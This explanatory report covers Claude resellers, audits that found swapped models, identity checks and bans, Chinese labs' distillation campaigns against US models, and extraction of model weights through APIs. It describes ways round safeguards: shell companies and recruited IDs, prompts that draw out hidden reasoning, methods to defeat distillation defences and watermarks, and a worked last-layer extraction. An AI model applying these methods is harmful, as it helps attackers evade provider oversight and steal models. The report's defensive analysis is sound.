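*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that resellers swap models. The team, most of whom work at CISPA, a German centre for information security, audited resellers that academic researchers had used. They searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 of them through an unauthorised reseller. They then traced the resellers' addresses to other projects and found 17 resellers used in 187 papers.

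The team tested only three of the 17 in depth, between September and December 2025. It bought access to eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek through each reseller, which made 24 combinations. Claude was not among them. The team used three main tests:

1. **Benchmarks.** The team sent the same exam questions to the official API and to the reseller, three times each, and compared the scores.
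2. **Fingerprinting.** A program called LLMmap asked a set of chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models. A reseller failed if the closest match wasn't the model it had advertised.
3. **Comparing distributions.** A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the team collected many answers and tested whether the reseller's varied in the same way as the official ones. This can reveal a difference but can't identify the other model.

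To measure the last two tests' error rates, the team set up its own servers, half of which ran a different model from the one advertised. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the checks on servers running the advertised model and missed 5% of the substitutions. The other test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

Eleven of the 24 combinations failed fingerprinting, whereas a 3% error rate would produce about one failure by chance. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price for it. But four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, and careless routing may explain those better than cost-cutting does.

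The most quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. All three resellers passed the fingerprint test for this model, though Qian cites the drop as evidence of model swapping. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the resellers ran the real model with its "thinking" reduced or switched off. Thinking is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and it uses tokens. The drop was almost the same at all three resellers, between 46.5 and 47.2 percentage points, so they may have shared a supplier or a setting.

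A customer therefore can't rely on a fingerprint test alone, because a reseller can run the right model badly. Choosing a more expensive reseller doesn't seem to help. The team found no link between price and lost accuracy, although 24 combinations are too few to rule out a modest link.

The audit shows that some popular resellers probably swapped models, but it can't show how often sellers of Claude do so. It also raises the possibility that some of the 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals, attribute results to the wrong model.

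### Anthropic's controls, from region blocks to selfies

According to *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude bans by 袁 (2026), Anthropic admitted only users in the United States and Britain when it opened Claude to the public in July 2023, and it has since added many countries but never mainland China. It also requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. These checks can show that someone has a foreign phone number and card, both of which merchants sell, but not who is using them.

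Until September 2025, a Chinese company could also buy access through a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic then barred companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. A Singapore company wholly owned by a Beijing firm therefore lost its right to use Claude.

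When it banned China-controlled firms, Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to help the military or to develop competing models. The ban was the first of its kind from a major US AI company and could have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

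Anthropic has to know who owns its customers to enforce its ownership rule. Ten months after the rule, Ant Financial and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies that had reportedly kept their access through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and other workarounds. Anthropic responded by expanding its detection systems and closing more accounts, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

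In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking selected users for identification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users must present a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic may ask for this when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks". The company Persona carries out the check. Anthropic later added checks on businesses, which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

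Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the privacy policy for these checks, which took effect in July, covered consumer accounts but not API customers. Anthropic's commercial terms already required API customers to help verify their identity. Checks on consumers can still affect API resale, because stations turn consumer subscriptions into API access. But selective checks miss many people, and Qian mentions that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering one.

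### OpenAI's verification of organisations

OpenAI started checking identities a year before Anthropic. In April 2025 it introduced Verified Organization, a programme that gave organisations access to advanced models if someone presented a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and some organisations weren't eligible, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

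OpenAI has since tightened the rule. According to its *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation. Depending on the product, OpenAI may ask for identification, business records or both, and it may compare the records with official registers. The one-per-person limit makes it harder to create accounts in bulk, because a merchant needs a new person for each verified account. Anthropic's help page doesn't mention such a limit.

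The two companies also use the checks differently. OpenAI asks for verification before it opens certain products, and an organisation that fails keeps the access it already has. This protects honest customers whose documents don't pass, but it also lets a reseller keep selling whatever its unverified accounts can access. Anthropic can also ask existing Claude users for ID as part of its integrity checks, so it can investigate an account that looks suspicious.

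Neither check tells the provider who sends requests through the account afterwards.

### Why a ban often just replaces an account

Qian argues that identity checks and bans fail when a reseller's station stands between the provider and the user. The provider sees the station's internet address and the account holder's details, but not the hundreds of people whose requests pass through the account. If it bans the account, the station moves its customers to another one, and they may not notice. If the provider closes a whole station, the merchants and customers remain, and someone can set up a replacement within hours. Qian points out that a terrorist could hide behind a station in the same way a student does.

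Anthropic's bans rose from 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to its July update. These totals cover all kinds of violation. They don't show how many people lost access, because one merchant may have opened thousands of the accounts.

Anthropic concedes part of Qian's argument. In October 2026 it told investors that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue that year, and that banned users could return through replacement accounts (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth*, 2026). 袁 calculates that those customers paid between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion, and assumes that a large share of it came from China, but Anthropic didn't say who the customers were. Anthropic expected these customers'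 share of its revenue to shrink because it had expanded its enforcement in August and September.

But if a request sent through a transfer station really reaches Claude, Claude answers it on computers that Anthropic controls, so Qian goes too far in writing that US providers don't control the model. Anthropic can still refuse a dangerous request without knowing who sent it, but it can't connect that request to the sender's earlier ones or stop the sender from coming back. That matters most when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and the station spreads them over several accounts.

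### What checks cost a reseller

The main reply to Qian is that identity checks can be useful even if some resellers get past them, because they can make access more expensive and leave evidence.

The cost depends on how long each account lasts. Qian reports that black-market sellers charged under $30 for iris scans collected for Worldcoin, an identity project. Suppose that a verified Claude account adds $30 to a reseller's costs and that the reseller charges a tenth of the official price:

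| Use before the ban, at official prices | Reseller's income | Share spent on the $30 identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3,000 | $300 | 10% |
| $1,000 | $100 | 30% |
| $300 | $30 | 100% |

An identity check does little on its own if Anthropic takes months to notice a resold account. If Anthropic finds these accounts quickly, the reseller has to raise its prices or stop selling. Bans also hurt resellers more when each replacement account requires another person's ID.

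Prices show little sign of having risen so far. Lenhard found discounts above 90% in June, two months after Anthropic's photo checks began, although many accounts probably hadn't faced a check by then. But resellers seem to have changed their methods. By October, some were setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). IANS relied on a South Korean newspaper's summary of The Information's reporting, so some details may have been distorted. If the account is right, it suggests that the cheaper routes had become less reliable.

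A shell company also leaves more evidence than a batch of fake accounts. It has a registration number and usually a bank account and named directors. It has accepted Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic could sue it for breach of contract, a claim that Microsoft couldn't easily make against people who used stolen keys. The ID of a stranger recruited to supply it is much less useful as evidence, since that person may know nothing about the business.

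Providers can also link accounts without knowing who owns them. Team Cymru gave the AI companies the internet addresses of the relays it had found, so a provider can look for accounts that use the same relay, even if each is registered with a different person's ID. Resellers can move to new addresses, but that costs them money too.

These costs matter to a reseller that competes on price and to a student who would rather use a cheap Chinese model than pay ten times as much for Claude. They matter far less to a government or a wealthy company that wants a few accounts for a specific purpose. Identity checks are therefore better at shrinking the mass market than at keeping out the customers Anthropic worries about most.

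### What honest customers give up

A transfer station's customers don't show the provider any ID, but honest customers do, and Persona keeps the images. Anthropic says it doesn't copy them to its own systems, train models on them or share them for marketing, but its staff can view the records through Persona when they need to, for example to review an appeal. These limits are sensible, but they don't remove the risk of a breach at Persona, which would be harder to recover from than a stolen API key because customers can't change their faces.

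Some people can't pass the identity checks. Both companies reject expired documents, photocopies and digital IDs, so someone whose only current ID is on a phone has to get another one. OpenAI's staff can't override a result and don't give details of the decision. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a paying customer complained that OpenAI's checking service had accepted their ID but OpenAI still refused them access to its advanced models, without giving a reason or letting them try again.

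Automated systems also ban some users who broke no rules, and ban some rule-breakers for the wrong reason. 袁 describes a user in mainland China who had hidden their location for over a year before Anthropic closed the account because its system judged them to be under 18. 袁 also reports that users appealed against 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026 and that Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them, about one in ten. The reversals amount to less than 0.4% of all the accounts Anthropic banned, but the true error rate may be higher because some people who are wrongly banned never appeal.

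Identity checks can harm people who have never used Claude. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks for someone else. A criminal who keeps the ID and face scan could later use them to open a bank account for fraud. The person who sold them for a few dollars would then have to explain the account to the police.

The regional ban excludes many people who pose no particular danger. Anthropic's argument about pressure from the Chinese state is much stronger for a large technology company than for a student working on a thesis, but the ban applies to both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers offer sponsored access for research where export rules allow it, or that co-authors in supported countries run the queries. Either option would give honest researchers less reason to use a transfer station and more certainty about which model they had tested.

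## Distillation campaigns against American models

Some customers of transfer stations want Claude's answers mainly as training data for their own models. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the teacher, often through fake accounts. AI companies also distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial.

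### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty programs:

1. The company chooses its prompts. It gathers 100,000 faulty programs, each with an automatic test that a correct version would pass.
2. It sends each program to the teacher and saves the repaired version, along with any reasoning that the teacher shows.
3. It filters the answers. It runs the tests and throws away repairs that fail, as well as refusals, duplicates and answers in which the teacher mentions its own name.
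4. It trains the student on the rest.

During training, the student receives a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability p to the token the teacher wrote next. The student's error on that token is −log p, which is 2.3 if p is 0.1 and 0.7 if p is 0.5. The training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

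A company that owns the teacher model can also use the probabilities the model assigned to every token it didn't output, which contain more information than the text alone. An outsider usually gets only the text and needs more answers to compensate.

A useful training set can be small. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters found this project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne carried the review in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

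The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its better attempts. The teacher writes the tasks or grades the attempts, rather than writing answers for the student to imitate.

### Why copying is cheaper, and what it leaves out

A developer that builds a skill from scratch has to pay for experiments to find out which training methods work, experts to write and grade examples, and huge numbers of training attempts, most of which teach the model little. A distiller pays only for the successful answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. At the price of Claude Opus 5.5, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost a total of $200.

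In the paper on its R1 model, the Chinese lab DeepSeek compared two ways of teaching mathematics to a mid-sized Qwen model. The Qwen model scored 47% on a hard American school competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after training on answers from R1 instead.

But the student learns only what appears in the answers. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, design or training methods, and it learns little about subjects nobody asked about. It also picks up mistakes that pass the filter. A small student may lack the capacity to do everything the teacher does, and a student that only imitates has no obvious way to surpass its teacher. When the teacher's developer releases a better model, the distiller has to collect new answers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

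Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computers. This is plausible, because a distiller has good reason to filter refusals out of the training data. However, a lab that builds a model without distillation also decides how much safety training to give it, so any capable model with weak safeguards poses this risk, whether or not it was distilled.

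### Anthropic's accusations against three labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the traffic to these companies partly by using metadata, the information that accompanies the text of a request.

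| Lab | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing; metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
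| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic didn't say how many accounts each lab used, except that Moonshot used hundreds. It also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their platforms.

A single request rarely looks suspicious. In one typical prompt, the sender asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning", as any honest analyst might. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek used more distinctive prompts, giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. This would produce step-by-step training data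 even if Claude's real reasoning stayed hidden.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

If Anthropic describes the evidence correctly, it is strong on who used the accounts but weaker on what the labs did with the answers, which Anthropic mostly had to infer from the requests. Some of the traffic may have come from employees who wanted help with their code or were comparing Claude with their own model, but 13 million exchanges seems like more than a lab would need for that. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic published neither the addresses nor the metadata. Anthropic also competes with these labs, and the accusations support its long-standing argument for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China.

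### The campaigns that followed

The traffic continued after the February disclosures. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic, in a letter Reuters saw in June, accused Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A programmer with a coding agent can easily make more, so a rate limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign.

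By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, including 151 million in Alibaba's, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). The larger figure for Alibaba may include the exchanges in the June letter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers these cases, reports that one campaign involved the company's strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos.

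Some labs apparently collected answers without writing the prompts themselves. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by The Hacker News, describes labs that silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude and others that bought users' transcripts from resellers. In May, Qian found no proof that anyone had bought such logs. Anthropic's accusation makes it more likely that this trade exists, but doesn't show how common it is.

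Other American companies reported similar activity. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, Microsoft's researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and Google found a growing number of attempts to copy Gemini. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that in February 2026, the same month as Anthropic's accusations, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

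### The White House memo and the September advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In the memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, Kratsios wrote that they used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The government promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable.

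The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios conceded the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities. According to the memo, the distillers produce similar models that they can sell for less.

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency followed with a joint advisory on 8 September. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three labs that Anthropic had named in February, and accused all six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

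SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports that StepFun spread its requests across a pool of employees' accounts, and that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Many of the requests went through transfer stations, and when a provider blocked one route, the software switched to another.

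The agencies wrote that the campaigns "likely" had the Chinese government's awareness. They presented no direct evidence that it ordered them.

They also criticized DeepSeek's claim that training its V3 model had cost $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. But most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Those models could have contributed to DeepSeek's later updates, but only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have helped with the original V3 and R1.

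Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### How much text the labs could have collected

Anthropic reports the number of exchanges, but the amount of training text also depends on their length. A short answer may be a few hundred tokens, while a long piece of reasoning or code can be many thousands. The agencies refer to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which suggests an average in the thousands. The table assumes 1,000 to 10,000 output tokens per exchange.

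| Campaign against Claude | Exchanges | Text at 1,000 tokens each | Text at 10,000 tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 million tokens | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Moonshot, to February | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, to August | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion |

Alibaba's output would have cost between $3 million and $30 million at Opus 5.5's list price, not counting input. A transfer station charging a tenth of that price would have cut the lower figure to about $300,000.

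These totals are small compared with the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language and general knowledge. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and the high estimate for its campaign is only about 4% of that. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the high estimate for its campaign is 0.01% of that. The campaigns that Anthropic detected therefore can't be the source of most of these models' knowledge.

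The comparison is very different for the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a pretrained model to reason, write code and use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times that number, and Alibaba's are nearly 190 times. Either company could have discarded 90% of its answers and still had more than 800,000. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal nearly a fifth of that number, and graded answers can be more useful than their number suggests.

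Distillation could explain much of a lab's progress in the skills that Anthropic lists, particularly coding and tool use, but it can't explain how the lab built a model capable of learning them or how it runs that model cheaply. The estimate could be too low, because it leaves out distillation from GPT and Gemini and any campaign against Claude that Anthropic missed. It could also be too high, because it counts answers that the labs may never have used. A proper test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the labs could do.

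### The main reason or one factor

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft, Reuters reported. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

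The published numbers fit the second view better, at least for DeepSeek. The American view is more plausible for MiniMax and Alibaba, whose campaigns were large and concentrated on the skills that are most expensive to develop. But to call distillation the "main reason", an official has to compare it with everything else the labs did, and neither the White House memo nor the advisory appears to do so.

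In an interview reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the whole industry uses distillation, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fake accounts. A company that hides behind 25,000 false identities is deceiving its supplier, even if its training program is the same as that of a company that openly asks for permission.

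Reuters pointed out that distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales, since Chinese developers can use it to gain abilities that they would otherwise need more computing power to develop. Anthropic replied that collecting and using answers at this scale also requires advanced chips, so the limits restrain distillation too. Both effects are probably real. Although a lab needs few chips to save an answer, it needs many to train a large student model and run it through millions of tasks.

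### Why providers forbid it when the law does not

A provider's price covers running the model and part of the cost of developing it, which is spread over many customers. If a customer can build a rival from a few million dollars' worth of answers, the provider ends up paying for its competitor's research. That is why OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict building competing models.

No US law specifically forbids training on another model's answers, and the more general laws fit badly:

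- **Copyright** protects human authors, and US courts have refused to treat a machine as one. Anthropic's commercial terms even give customers the rights to Claude's outputs.
- **Trade secret law** generally lets people study a product that they bought honestly. Lying to get access can make the same study unlawful, so fake accounts or tricks to expose hidden reasoning would give a provider a better case.
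- **Export controls** don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune after Anthropic asked the government for help against Alibaba.

A lab that uses stolen API keys or credit cards commits fraud, whatever it does with the model's answers. But a lab that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms, and a US judgment for breach of contract would be hard to enforce in China.

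Congress is considering a more direct approach. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April, would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The sanctions would also cover companies that signed no contract. The government would still have to distinguish ordinary distillation from extraction by deception, as Anthropic does, and a law drafted too broadly could also apply to university researchers who train small models on a few thousand answers.

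### Spotting a campaign in the traffic

Anthropic's main defence is to look for patterns across accounts. It has built classifiers that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and it looks for prompts meant to draw out Claude's reasoning. The three agencies also suggest checking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for groups of accounts that behave alike.

To detect distillation, providers need to look for patterns across requests. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for testing defences, starts from the observation that a provider can't tell a distiller's query from a legitimate one. Transfer stations make the patterns harder to see. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the labs' traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

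Anthropic hasn't published its classifiers' error rates, which matter a great deal when most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has 5 million accounts, distillers use 25,000 of them, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 22,500 distillers' accounts and 49,750 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. A company that tests a new product on 100,000 similar questions would likely be wrongly flagged.

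Reported exchanges grew from 16 million in February to nearly 200 million in September. Detection could have improved, or the campaigns could have grown faster than Anthropic could close accounts. Either way, the labs collected a great deal before losing access. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters often abused the special programmes for these groups, so honest applicants now face more paperwork.

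### Hiding or rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also make each answer less useful for training. The simplest way is to hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, since a student model can learn a method from the full steps as well as a result. A distiller can respond by asking for the reasoning afterwards, as DeepSeek did with Claude. Claude's reconstruction may differ from how it really reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of a way to find out where an answer went wrong.

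In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote the teacher model's reasoning so that it stayed coherent and led to the correct answer but was worse as training material. Simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting made the reasoning much less useful for training student models, and the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. If that holds up in practice, honest customers would lose very little.

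The team also used rewriting to add a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student model learns in training. The provider can later query a suspected copy to test for the pattern. In the experiments, this worked reliably, with almost no false alarms. A watermark would give outsiders evidence they can check, which Anthropic's accusations lack, though it doesn't prevent distillation. It would be especially useful against open-weight models, since anyone can query those as often as they like.

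These results may not hold against a determined distiller. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including the one by Ma and colleagues, assumed a naive distiller who asks each question once and trains on the answer. A real distiller could ask several times and keep the best answer, or have another model rewrite the text before training, which might also remove a watermark. Some APIs let the customer write the beginning of the model's answer, and a distiller could use that to steer the model into revealing more. The labs in Anthropic's reports had the money and staff to try all of these methods.

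### Giving suspects worse answers

The three agencies went further and recommended that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by making the reasoning shallower. They advised against telling the account holder, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. AI safety researchers would get a warning.

Secretly degrading a suspected distiller's answers could do more damage than a ban, because a distiller who trains on them without noticing wastes both time and money. But The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation also get worse answers and have no way to know. Unlike banned customers, who can appeal or go to a competitor, they keep paying full price and may use faulty code or a bad contract summary.

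Secrecy also protects the provider less than it seems to. A lab with thousands of accounts can send the same test questions through all of them and drop the accounts that score badly, much as Zhang and colleagues compared resellers with the official API. An honest customer with one account can't make that comparison. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) suggests a fairer arrangement, in which the provider shows the original reasoning to authorised users and an edited version to everyone else. If the provider also kept the answers correct when rewriting them and publicly disclosed the practice, honest customers would be spared most of the harm.

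### Sharing evidence between providers

A lab that loses its Claude accounts can turn to GPT or Gemini, and each provider sees only its own part of the traffic. If Anthropic shares the IP addresses and payment details behind a campaign, OpenAI can look for the same ones. Anthropic already shares this kind of evidence with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Providers also exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to a critical essay from Fudan University in Shanghai.

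The agencies want much more of this information sharing, including from cloud platforms and companies that route requests. SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't propose an organiser or explain what legal protection participants would need. The companies are competitors, and information about who uses a model and how much is commercially valuable.

Sharing information about suspicious accounts can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels a start-up as a front for a Chinese lab, the start-up could lose access to every major model on the same day. Providers could reduce that risk by sharing the evidence instead of the verdict, and by checking any evidence they receive against their own records before they close an account.

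## Recovering part of a model through its API

Distillation doesn't reveal the original model's weights. In model extraction, an attacker tries to get the weights themselves. They send chosen requests, treat each answer as an equation and solve for the numbers inside the model. (Usage varies: *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) counts distillation as extraction too, and puts the recovery of parameters in a category of its own.)

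In 2016 this method could recover whole models because the models cloud companies hosted were small. But researchers have recovered only the last layer of commercial language models, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 to make this harder.

### Solving for a small model

Logistic regression is a formula for estimating the probability of an event from a few inputs. Suppose a lender sells access to a model that estimates the chance of default from two inputs, x₁ for debt and x₂ for missed payments:

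p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The lender keeps the weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b secret. But a customer who receives the exact probability can run the formula backwards:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The customer chose x₁ and x₂ and can calculate the left side from the answer. That leaves three unknowns, so three answers are enough.

| x₁ | x₂ | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
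| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

So w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 0.5. The customer can now work out the lender's estimate for any applicant without paying for another request. For example, the estimate is 0.82 when both inputs are 1.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues applied this to larger models. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable answers determine it, no matter how much data its owner trained it on. Recovering each of their test models took 41 requests on average, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's service at the time.

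They also trained models on Amazon's service and then extracted them through its API. One model recognised handwritten digits from 64 numbers describing each image. With ten possible digits, it had 10 × (64 + 1) = 650 unknowns. The team sent 650 requests, paid seven cents and got a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. Neural networks were harder to extract because their equations can't be solved directly. The team fitted a small network with 2,225 unknowns to 11,125 answers, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

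The obvious defence is to return only a verdict, such as "likely to default", without the probability. The customer then has to search for the inputs at which the verdict flips. For the simplest models, this took about 2,050 requests on average, 50 times as many as when the API returned probabilities. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 requests, the defence is not much use, because it raises the cost of the attack only from two cents to about a dollar.

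Rounding the probabilities helps even less. If the lender rounds to two decimal places, the customer calculates w₁ as 1.99 and w₂ as 0.51, which is close enough for most purposes. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one based on verdicts alone.

### The narrow last layer of a language model

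A large language model has billions of unknown parameters, and its layers combine them in ways that nobody can simply reverse. The last layer is an exception, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover it.

Before writing each token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers h, its hidden state. The length of this list, d, is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model multiplies the two:

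z = Wh

The result z contains a score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. OpenAI's babbage-002 chose among 101,281 tokens but had a width of only 1,536, so 1,536 numbers determined all 101,281 scores. A toy model with four tokens and a width of two shows why this matters:

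| Token | Row of W | Score for prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Score for prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Score for prompt C, h = (5, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees the scores but not W or the hidden state h. Column C equals twice column A plus column B. Any further prompt will also produce some mixture of A and B, because the hidden state has only two numbers. Although each answer contains four scores, all the answers lie on a plane, so the attacker concludes that the model's width is two.

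For a real model, the attacker collects full lists of scores until each new list is a mixture of earlier ones. For a model 2,048 wide, that takes slightly more than 2,048 lists.

### What singular value decomposition adds

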